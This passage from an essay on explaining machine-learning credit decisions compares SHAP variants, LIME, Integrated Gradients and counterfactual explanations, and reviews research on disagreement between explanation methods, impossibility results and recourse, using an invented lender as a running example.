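The choice of version hardly matters for the refused applicant, because savings and loans are only weakly related among these applicants. Conditional averaging changes 0.725 to 0.733 and 0.42 to 0.429, and her shares become −0.0001 for savings and −0.3049 for the loan. When two features are closely related, the versions can produce very different shares.

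Janzing and colleagues use an extreme example, adapted here to lending. A lender has two records of whether each applicant has savings, one from the application form and one from the bank's files, and the two always agree. Half of all applicants have savings. The model uses only the record from the form, and gives a score of 1 to people with savings and 0 to people without. An applicant with savings therefore scores 0.5 above the average, and a feature attribution divides that difference between the two records.

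The interventional version gives 0.5 to the form and nothing to the bank's files. In the conditional version, either record reveals the other, so whichever is added first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each record gets 0.25, so half the credit goes to the bank's files, which the model never uses.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, however people's savings, loans and incomes are related in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, they argue, one should set it and let the others vary as they usually do. Conditional averaging instead gives the output expected after *observing* the input, which also reflects everything that tends to accompany it. Their argument applies the distinction between intervening and observing from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

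Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional averages. These were hard to compute, so they used independent averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent averages, and that estimating the conditional averages more accurately would therefore make it worse.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it relies on the model's scores for impossible cases, here applicants whose form shows savings but whose bank file doesn't. This is harmless if the model doesn't use the bank file, but not if it uses both records and gives strange scores when they differ.

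### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. They call the interventional version "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, and the conditional version "true to the data" because it spreads credit among features that carry the same information. They illustrate each version with an experiment.

The first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict default and computed interventional and conditional Shapley values for each applicant. They then changed up to ten of each applicant's features to the population average, one at a time, in the order given by each type of Shapley value. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one.

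That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value of a feature is the change in score from moving that feature to its average, as the formula above shows. The experiment therefore tested the ranking on the same quantity used to produce it. A stronger argument for interventional values is that an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model doesn't use, so an explanation of a loan decision shouldn't give that feature any credit.

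The aim of the second experiment was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a group of related genes. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, because one of the 40 could still get credit when the model had used a related gene instead.

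But they also found a faster way to get much the same benefit. The elastic net, a different kind of linear model, already spreads its weights among related genes, and interventional values worked well with it. Fitting it took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours. This weakens the case for using conditional values even where their purpose is legitimate, at least for linear models.

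A supervisor might still want the conditional version, because it might help detect a lender that had removed a forbidden feature but kept others that stand in for it. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The conditional version still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can also find stand-ins. The conditional version also has a drawback: adding body mass index to the explanation reduced the shares of the other features, even though the model had not changed.

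*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use each version, and lists the difficulty of estimating conditional averages as a disadvantage of the conditional version. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version for people who know which features influence which others. If a larger income leads to larger savings, this version can credit income with both its direct effect and its effect through savings. If two features are related only because they share a common cause, it gives the same answer as the interventional version.

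The interventional version seems the better choice for someone who wants to know how a lender's model produced her score, provided that someone checks how the model behaves on unrealistic combinations of feature values. A lender needs to say which version it uses because, according to Sarpong and Commey, a feature's Shapley value is underdetermined until someone specifies how the method treats missing features.

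### LIME and Integrated Gradients

As Ragodos and colleagues describe it, LIME generates invented cases similar to the one being explained, has the model score them, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to cases closer to the original. A penalty drops less influential features to keep the explanation short. The formula's coefficients are the attribution, and they don't have to add up to any difference between scores.

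The result depends on how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the procedure is run without penalties, with the four rows of the lender's table as the refused applicant's neighbourhood. If all four rows count equally, the best linear formula has a coefficient of −0.2 for savings and −0.1 for another loan, so savings appear to lower her score. If a row's weight is divided by ten for each feature that differs from her application, the coefficients are about +0.13 and −0.43, and savings appear to raise it. The second formula is more accurate for applications close to hers, since savings would in fact raise her score, but a reader can't tell from the coefficients which weighting produced them.

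Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 for neural networks, compares a case with a single baseline, like the last two rows of the baseline table. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case and keeps track of how steeply the score changes with each feature on the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of the score in feature i along the line from x′ to x

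where x is the case and x′ is the baseline. Averaging along the line matters because the slope at the case itself can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of x = 0 and a case at x = 1. The score rises by 0.993 between the two, but it has almost levelled off by the end, where the slope is only 0.034. A method that looks only at that slope would rate the feature as nearly irrelevant, whereas Integrated Gradients gives it the full 0.993.

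Integrated Gradients attributions, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the two scores. For the formula version of the lender's model, 0.9 − 0.6S − 0.5L + 0.8SL, the two methods give the same attributions for both approved baselines (0 and −0.5 for one, −0.2 and 0 for the other), but they don't always give the same answers. Integrated Gradients also needs a score that changes smoothly with each feature, so it doesn't suit decision trees.

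### How often methods disagree

People who use several of these methods on the same prediction may therefore get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the numbers from different methods weren't directly comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and in which direction each pushed the prediction.

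Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The first four use only the k features with the largest attributions in each explanation, and the other two use any set of features the user chooses.

| Measure | What it calculates for a pair of explanations |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in the same position in both |
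| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with both the same position and the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed) |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order |

They then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, on models trained on tabular, text and image data. One tabular dataset, with seven features, came from COMPAS, an American tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features.

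On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when the features were large patches, but Integrated Gradients and another slope method, SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were single pixels. Less strict measures, such as one that gives partial credit for nearly matching ranks, showed slightly less disagreement throughout.

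Random error can't account for much of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or well beyond the recommended number. For the COMPAS data they scored all 128 sets of features, so those Shapley values were exact. Two pairs of methods agreed consistently, and the methods in each pair measure roughly the same thing. One pair was the plain slope at the case and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over slightly altered copies of the case. The other was Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies the slope by the feature's value. Agreement was consistently weaker between methods from different pairs.

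Two exact attributions can fail these tests, as the example of the invented lender shows. The refused applicant's top feature is her other loan when she is compared with the whole population, but it is her lack of savings when she is compared with an approved applicant who has savings and another loan. Feature agreement for the single top feature is zero, although neither attribution contains an error.

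### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, five pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. They had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so the results can't be used to estimate how often people face such conflicts, only how they choose when they do. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and the method that multiplies slope by value only 7.0% of the time.

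Participants' reasons for preferring a method had little to do with the model. About a third of the time, they cited the method's theory, stability or recency. Almost as often, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Another 23% said that LIME and SHAP were the usual tools for tabular data.

Fourteen of 19 participants said they had run into disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way of settling the matter. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The widely repeated finding that 86% of practitioners rely on ad hoc rules or don't know what to do refers to 12 of these 14 people.

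One later response, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), changes the model by letting developers control the amount of disagreement between explainers during training. This may keep a bank from giving two different reasons for one refusal, but agreement doesn't show that the reason is right, because two methods can make the same error.

More recent work has found that a single method can give different explanations for the same case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares explanations that use a continuous feature, such as an exact age, with explanations that group its values into a few bands. Grouping changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of cases, yet in some conditions up to 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values with no change of class. The changes were mostly in the size of the attributions, not in which feature ranked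 first. Some change is expected because grouping alters the input that the method explains. For LIME, rerunning the program changed the ranking of features more than grouping did.

Sarpong and Commey argue that methods which compute different quantities should not be expected to match. In their view, asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. Their argument accounts well for the conflict between the lender's baselines, and for much of what Krishna and colleagues measured. It doesn't account for LIME's variation between runs, where only the random sample changes. Even with a complete checklist, a loan officer would not know which of several well-documented answers to give the applicant.

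### What an attribution states correctly

A SHAP attribution has an exact meaning when the baseline and the way of filling in missing features are known. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. If the program has calculated these values correctly, the attribution is accurate in this sense however complicated the model is.

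A nonzero share in the interventional version also proves that the model uses the feature. If no value of the feature could ever change the score, revealing it would never move the expected score, and its share would be exactly zero. So an auditor who finds that a forbidden feature has a share too large to be sampling error has evidence that the model uses it. A nonzero share in the conditional version doesn't prove this, as the example of the two savings records shows.

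An attribution is even more useful in an additive model, because a feature moves the score by the same amount whatever order the features are considered in. Suppose the lender replaced its table with the formula 0.6 + 0.2S − 0.3L. The average score of its 1,000 applicants would be 0.515, and the refused applicant would score 0.3. Her attributions would be −0.02 for savings and −0.195 for the other loan. If she also knew that 10% of applicants have savings and 35% have another loan, she could divide each attribution by her distance from the average and recover the weights, 0.2 and −0.3, which the model applies to every applicant.

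Interactions break this link between the shares and a general rule. Some versions of SHAP report interactions separately, and Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards that would include whether a model's interactions are weak enough for its SHAP values to be informative about its predictions. Without such additions, the lender can still truthfully tell the refused applicant, "Your score was 0.305 below the average of our last 1,000 applicants, and SHAP assigns all of that difference to your other loan." If the lender shortens this to "we refused you because of your other loan", she cannot know that SHAP would have assigned the whole difference to savings if she had been compared with an approved applicant who also has another loan.

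## Why an attribution does not say what would change the decision

If the refused applicant had savings and nothing else about her changed, her score would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 and the lender would approve her. Yet SHAP gave her lack of savings a share of zero when it compared her with the whole applicant population. A share of zero therefore does not mean that savings had nothing to do with her refusal.

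The formula for the lender's model, 0.9 − 0.6S − 0.5L + 0.8SL, shows how this happens. The terms containing S give the effect of gaining savings:

−0.6 + 0.8L

This is +0.2 for someone with another loan (L = 1) and −0.6 for someone without one (L = 0). Only +0.2 applies to her, but SHAP also uses the loan status of the people it compares her with. When it compares her with an applicant who has savings and no other loan, it averages the two effects and assigns savings a value of −0.2. That is why the comparisons with the two groups of savers cancelled out.

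The lender's other groups get some shares that are worse than a misleading zero.

| Applicant | Score | Share of savings | Score if savings changed | Share of other loan | Score if other loan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No savings, no other loan | 0.9 | +0.040 | 0.3 | +0.155 | 0.4 |
| No savings, another loan | 0.4 | 0.000 | 0.6 | −0.305 | 0.9 |
| Savings, no other loan | 0.3 | −0.420 | 0.9 | +0.015 | 0.6 |
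| Savings, another loan | 0.6 | −0.060 | 0.4 | −0.045 | 0.3 |

The sign of a feature's share does not always show whether changing that feature would help the applicant. Applicants in the bottom row have negative shares for both features, yet changing either one would get them rejected. An applicant with savings and no other loan has a slightly positive share for having no other loan, yet taking one out would get him approved. Treating a negative share as a reason to change a feature and a positive share as a reason to leave it alone gives the right direction in 1,550 of 2,000 cases (two features for each of 1,000 applicants), mainly because it works for the largest group.

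In a 2021 analysis of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on their measure of patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this analysis and argues that Shapley values alone could not establish that conclusion, though it does not show that the conclusion was false.

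### One attribution, three kinds of behaviour

The invented lender's misleading shares come from an interaction, but attributions can mislead without one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this from four premises:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the explained score minus the average score over the baseline.
- The method is *linear*. If a model is a sum of terms that each use one feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model.
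- The class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever behaviour near the case the user has in mind, the class includes models that behave that way there and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere.
- The baseline reaches beyond the range of values the user is asking about.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, and if the baseline is the training data, one training case outside the range satisfies the last premise. The proof covers the interventional version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it for later work. The proof also assumes features that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to the lender's four-row table.

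To see how the premises combine, suppose the lender scores applicants on income alone and is choosing between three models. Each model interpolates linearly between the scores below.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| $30,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $35,000 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| $50,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An applicant earns $30,000, and the baseline is an approved applicant who earns $50,000. Models A, B and C all give her a score of 0.4 and the baseline a score of 0.6. Income is the only feature, so by completeness its attribution is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 in all three models. But a $3,000 raise would increase her score by 0.03 under model A, decrease it by 0.03 under model B and leave it unchanged under model C. Adding other features in separate terms doesn't solve this problem, because linearity keeps income's attribution at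 −0.2.

Attributions can also differ when models behave the same way near the case. If model A rose to 0.9 instead of 0.6 at $50,000, income's attribution would be −0.5, although small increases in income would have the same effect as before.

### No better than guessing, in the worst case

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a diagnostic test. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a raise would hurt her score, and uses a rule to decide this from the attribution. The rule's *sensitivity* is the probability that it reports harm when a raise would hurt her score, and its *specificity* is the probability that it reports no harm when a raise would not. Each is the figure for the models on which the rule does worst.

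Suppose that on seeing −0.2 her rule answers "harm" with probability p. Under model B this is the right answer, so sensitivity is at most p. Under model A it is wrong, so specificity is at most 1 − p. Therefore

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "harm" gives 1 + 0. Both rules ignore the attribution and total 1, and no rule based on the attribution can total more. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this limit for every case and every pair of behaviours that satisfy the premises. It applies both to whether raising or lowering a feature would help and to whether the model responds to the feature at all.

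A rule could work for nearly every model and still fail the inequality because of two exceptions, so this result doesn't mean that a rule is wrong half the time on the models people use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate an average for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. That is better than guessing, but a bank that gave the wrong advice to a quarter of its rejected applicants would be serving them poorly.

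### Trained networks on eight datasets

The theorem leaves open whether networks trained on real data behave well enough for attributions to work anyway. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, including credit approvals, chess outcomes and the ages of abalone, and three were sets of images. The credit networks were 80% accurate on average.

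They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature gave a higher average score than lowering it, and if the score was unusually sensitive to that feature. They took 20 test cases from each dataset and calculated attributions by several methods. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each case with one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the model on the copies. They repeated the test with 40 different cut-offs for what counted as a large attribution.

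SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain slope of the score sometimes did much better on tabular data, though they also failed in many cases. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the models for tabular data were simpler, so the slope at a case was a better guide to how the model behaved near it.

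The result for SHAP is partly due to the rule used to interpret it, which predicted that raising a feature would help if its attribution was above the cut-off. That rule can fail even for a linear model, as the example of years in a job showed, because anyone below the average gets a negative attribution for a feature that helps. A more careful user would first divide the attribution by the feature's value minus its average. The same problem probably explains why Integrated Gradients did better when the baseline was every feature's minimum than when it was every feature's average, since no one can be below the minimum.

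The experiments are therefore good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, of which Bilodeau and colleagues cite published examples. The experiments are weaker evidence about how much a careful user could recover, but the theorem applies to careful users too, because it covers every possible rule for reading the attribution.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem assumes a rich model class, so it no longer applies if we know enough about the model to drop that assumption. If the model is linear, for example, the division just described gives the exact weight of each feature.

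Knowing that a model is additive is not enough to work out from a single attribution what would change the decision, because the model can still be nonlinear in ways the attribution doesn't reveal. Models A, B and C are all additive, since each has only one term, and Bilodeau and colleagues also build their counterexamples from additive models. Additivity becomes useful to someone who can see attributions for many cases.

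If the lender guarantees a monotonicity constraint, under which more income never lowers a score, that rules out model B. The applicant then knows from the guarantee, not the attribution, that a raise can't hurt. But she still can't tell from the attribution of −0.2 whether a raise would help, because models A and C both satisfy the constraint.

Changing the feature and running the model again is more direct. For the invented lender, one extra run shows that savings would raise the refused applicant's score to 0.6. Continuous features have infinitely many values to try, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that random trials work if the score can't change too steeply. In their example, the tester wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% could move the score by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs find such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number is that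 high mostly because ten features vary together. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one feature.

A lender can easily run a typical credit model 20,000 times, but the applicant can't run it at all. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that people should define the question first and then choose a method that answers it directly. That seems right, but it means the lender would have to test on the applicant's behalf what would happen if she had savings. The slope reliably answers questions about extremely small changes, even where SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not, but few applicants want to know the effect of an extra dollar.

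### Relevance in the logical sense

Another criticism comes from researchers who apply formal logic to models. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from sets of features that guarantee a decision, meaning that the decision stays the same as long as these features keep the applicant's values, whatever values the other features take. A guaranteeing set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

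Huang and Marques-Silva note that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that could reverse the decision if they changed together.

The refused applicant's other loan and her lack of savings guarantee refusal only in combination. The lender would approve her if she had savings, and it approves people with neither savings nor another loan, so both features are relevant. SHAP nevertheless gives savings an attribution of zero, and Huang and Marques-Silva count a zero for a relevant feature as one of the basic failures of Shapley values.

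The opposite failure is more surprising. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, present a decision tree with four yes/no features, which works out as follows when retold as a lending rule. The lender approves applicants who have never defaulted and who offer exactly one of three kinds of security. An applicant has never defaulted and offers no security, so the lender refuses her. It would have refused her with a default as well, since the missing securities guarantee refusal, and so her clean record is irrelevant. If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0 and all 16 combinations of features are equally common, the Shapley values are:

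- clean record, +0.1719
- each missing security, −0.1198

The irrelevant feature has the largest value. Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 possible yes/no rules with four features, leaving out the two that give everybody the same answer. In 61.72% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one applicant, and in 1.90% an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one. Each rule covers 16 applicants and needs only one failure to count, so the percentages per applicant are lower. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for about 10% of all the applicants. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such rules exist for any number of features.

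### Does this refute Shapley values?

Marques-Silva and Huang consider Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". A defender could reply that the clean record's positive value is justified. The lender approves 3 of the 16 possible combinations, all of them among the 8 with a clean record. If nothing else is known, learning that the applicant has never defaulted therefore doubles her chance of approval. Shapley values are designed to take such partial knowledge into account, while logical relevance depends only on which features can guarantee or reverse the decision.

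Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the signs of the values do not resolve the conflict. The clean record has a positive value and the missing securities have negative ones, but the clean record plays no part in either producing the refusal or reversing it. They also found that in 11.65% of the rules an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign.

The examples refute the idea that a feature's rank shows how much the decision depended on it. They don't show that Shapley values fail to measure the quantity they are defined to measure. The percentages also don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because hardly any of the 65,534 rules resemble a model anyone would train.

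Huang and Marques-Silva also propose a replacement that ranks features by how often they appear in the minimal sets of features that guarantee the decision, giving smaller sets more weight. Irrelevant features get a score of zero, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Another possible repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(B) from the average score to 1 if the features in B guarantee the decision and 0 if they don't. Each feature of the lender's refused applicant then gets 0.5. In the rule with three kinds of security, each missing security gets one third and the clean record gets zero. Huang and Marques-Silva's argument suggests that any such repair would probably take a lot of computation. If shares respected relevance, we could use them to identify the relevant features, which is computationally hard for many kinds of model, though manageable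 for a single decision tree. Relevance also has the drawback that a feature counts as relevant even if it matters only in combination with values that hardly anyone has.

### Why useful advice has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study attributions meant to show people how to get a better decision. They call a method *recourse sensitive* if its attributions reflect the changes that would get the user a better decision, and *robust* if a small change in the case never causes a large change in the attribution. They prove that, in general, no method that produces a single attribution can be both.

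Suppose a bank approves loans of up to $8,000 under a quick scheme and loans of $12,000 or more against property, but refuses everything in between. Applicants are willing to change the amount by up to $2,500. Someone who asks for $9,000 can get approved only by asking for less, so the amount needs a negative attribution. At $11,000, only a larger request would be approved, so the attribution needs to be positive. Unless the attribution jumps from negative to positive, it must be zero at some amount in between. An applicant who asks for that amount gets no advice, even though at least one of the two changes would get her approved.

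Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their result also covers counterfactual explanations, since the change a counterfactual proposes is also a list of numbers, one for each feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their own theorem applies to any case, whereas the conflict that Fokkema and colleagues describe arises where the best direction switches.

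The jump is accurate here because the best advice does change abruptly, though designers often treat instability as a defect. Fokkema and colleagues suggest letting a method return several attributions. An applicant who asked for $10,000 could then learn that either $8,000 or $12,000 would work, which is more useful to her than either answer alone.

### An explanation card for SHAP

In their 2026 work on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues keep SHAP but require the provider to check what the recipient can conclude from it. Their example is a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for his age is −0.22. The doctor might draw three conclusions, none of which is safe:

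- Patients of a similar age who are similar in other ways have similar SHAP values for age.
- The patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were 53, because a plot of many patients shows SHAP values of about zero at that age.
- Predicted risk rises with age in general, because the SHAP values in the plot do.

A reader can check the claim about similar patients against the plot. Most patients aged about 43 in the example have values between −0.3 and −0.1, so the claim holds there. In a different model, a random forest with trees of unlimited depth, some patients of nearly the same age had positive values and others had negative ones.

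A stable plot is not enough to support the claims about getting older. Günther and colleagues show that the model's score for one patient falls when only his age increases, even though the SHAP values for age rise with age among his neighbours. The plot leaves out the SHAP values of the other features, which also count towards the score. A change in age can alter the SHAP value of chest pain during exercise, for example, if the model treats such pain as more serious at certain ages.

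Both claims would hold if the model were additive. Each feature's SHAP value would then depend only on that feature, so the plot for age would show exactly how the score changes with age, apart from a constant. Conversely, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive.

Few real models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues measure how close a model is to additive by the variance that remains in each SHAP value once the value of its own feature is known. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d features, an additive model can approximate the original among those patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1 in the score.

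To make the card, the provider takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and plots their SHAP values for age. For each neighbour, it then varies the age, keeps everything else fixed and runs the model again. This gives each neighbour a curve, which the provider shifts to pass through that neighbour's point on the plot. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest curves at each age. If the gap between the lines is narrow, the plot is a fair guide to what the model does when age changes, but if the gap is wide, the doctor should not use the plot for that purpose.

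One model of 100 small trees produced a narrow envelope for one patient and a very wide one for another, so a provider can't certify a model once and reuse the result for every patient.

The same construction works for the invented lender if all four groups count as neighbours. For people with savings, the envelope runs from −0.56 to +0.20. The refused applicant's SHAP value for savings is zero, so the card would show that gaining savings might lower her score by up to 0.56 or raise it by up to 0.20. She would learn much more from running the model again on her application with savings added, but the card would stop her from concluding that savings don't matter.

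A narrow envelope can also help a doctor judge whether a different feature value would reverse the decision. In one example card, the patient's score is 0.565 and the model classifies anyone above zero as sick. A different age would reverse the classification only if it lowered the score by at least 0.565, and the doctor can check whether the envelope allows a fall that large. But the envelope covers changes to one feature at a time, and only for values found among the neighbours, so it doesn't cover a patient whose age and blood pressure both rise. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors who receive the cards make fewer mistakes.

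## Counterfactual explanations and the advice people draw from them

A counterfactual explanation tells the affected person what the model would have decided if certain facts of the case had been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this as a way to explain decisions without describing the inside of the model. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000 a year and would have offered him one if he earned £45,000.

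"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement with two parts. The first is that the model returned a certain score because certain features had certain values. The second is that the model would have returned a different score if those features had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. Much of the later debate is about whether one statement can do all three.

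### Finding the closest case

It is true but useless to tell an applicant that a millionaire would have got the loan. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces the desired score. Their program searches for the case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real case, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, y′ is the desired score and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two cases. The first term penalises candidates that miss the desired score, and the second penalises candidates far from the real case. The program raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target. Because a search can get stuck on a candidate that only beats its immediate neighbours, they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

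The distance needs a common scale for features as different as income and years in a job. They suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person's value of feature k lies from the median. Dividing by it makes a given change count less when the feature varies a lot. Summing absolute differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

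The choice of distance measure can greatly change the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The network predicted below-average grades for one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and they asked what would have given him an average prediction. Using ordinary squared distances, the program raised his exam score to 20.6 and his grade-point average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Using the formula above, it left his grade-point average unchanged and raised his exam score to 34.9. Both counterfactuals were true of the network, because it would have predicted average grades in either case.

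The formula doesn't work for the invented lender. More than half of its applicants have no savings and more than half have no other loan, so the median absolute deviation of both features is zero, and the formula divides by that number. The lender could instead count how many features change.

### Two ways to reverse one refusal

Counted that way, the refused applicant has two closest counterfactuals.

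| Change to her application | Features changed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | Refuse |
| Build savings | 1 | 0.6 | Approve |
| Clear the other loan | 1 | 0.9 | Approve |
| Do both | 2 | 0.3 | Refuse |

The lender can truthfully tell her that its model would have approved her if she had savings, or if she didn't have the other loan. Anyone who can run the model can check either claim with a single run, however complicated the model is. Neither claim depends on a baseline, unlike the SHAP share of zero for her savings.

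A closest counterfactual also proves that the model uses every feature it changes, because if the model ignored one of them, leaving that feature unchanged would have given a closer counterfactual. The model may also use features that the counterfactual leaves unchanged. For example, "Clear the other loan" doesn't mention savings, although savings would also have reversed the refusal.

If the lender gives her both counterfactuals, she might reasonably make both changes. Her score would then be 0.3, and the lender would refuse her again. Both counterfactuals are true, but she would have assumed that two helpful changes are better than one, which is not the case in this model.

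The two statements also don't explain why the model draws the line where it does. People with savings and another loan may really repay more often, or the model may have learned a quirk from the 50 people in that group. The lender chose the threshold of 0.5, and if it had chosen 0.65, savings would not have helped her. Wachter and colleagues don't try to convey a model's logic, because they doubt that a layperson could follow it in a network with millions of parameters.

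### Someone has to choose

Most models have many more than two features, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, note that a complex one could have thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision. An applicant can use only a few of them, so the lender has to choose. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that this choice relies on assumptions that people easily overlook:

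- Each change to a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The training data alone can show which changes are equally large.
- The advice has no bearing on the rest of the person's life.
- The model is stable over time and monotonic, and it gives only yes-or-no outcomes.

The second assumption is built into distances like the one above. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender in whose data an extra year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another in whose data it is equivalent to $10,000. Suppose both would approve an applicant if she earned $8,000 more or had been in her job a year longer. For the first lender, the raise is a distance of 1.6 and the extra year a distance of 1, so it advises her to wait. For the second, the raise is a distance of 0.8, so it advises her to earn more. Neither lender has asked which change would be easier for her, and neither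 can work that out from the spread of other people's incomes.

Advice that is sensible for getting a loan may be bad overall. Someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to stay in his current job because a lender told him that longer employment would help his application.

The yes-or-no assumption can cost a borrower money, because lenders also decide what interest rate to charge. What gets her a loan at a high rate may differ from what gets her one at a low rate. If the lender explains only how to qualify for the expensive loan, she may not realise that a cheaper one exists. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could base its explanation on whichever rate earns it the most. Explanations should give applicants some power over decisions about them, but choosing what to disclose gives the lender a new power.

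A well-meaning lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans to choose good advice, so it would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several varied counterfactuals and letting her choose, and some companies go further and provide simulators where people can try out changes. This seems better than having the lender guess, although every extra answer reveals a little more of the model. A longer list would be safe for the refused applicant only if it included the combination of changes that fails.

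### Advice that fails close by

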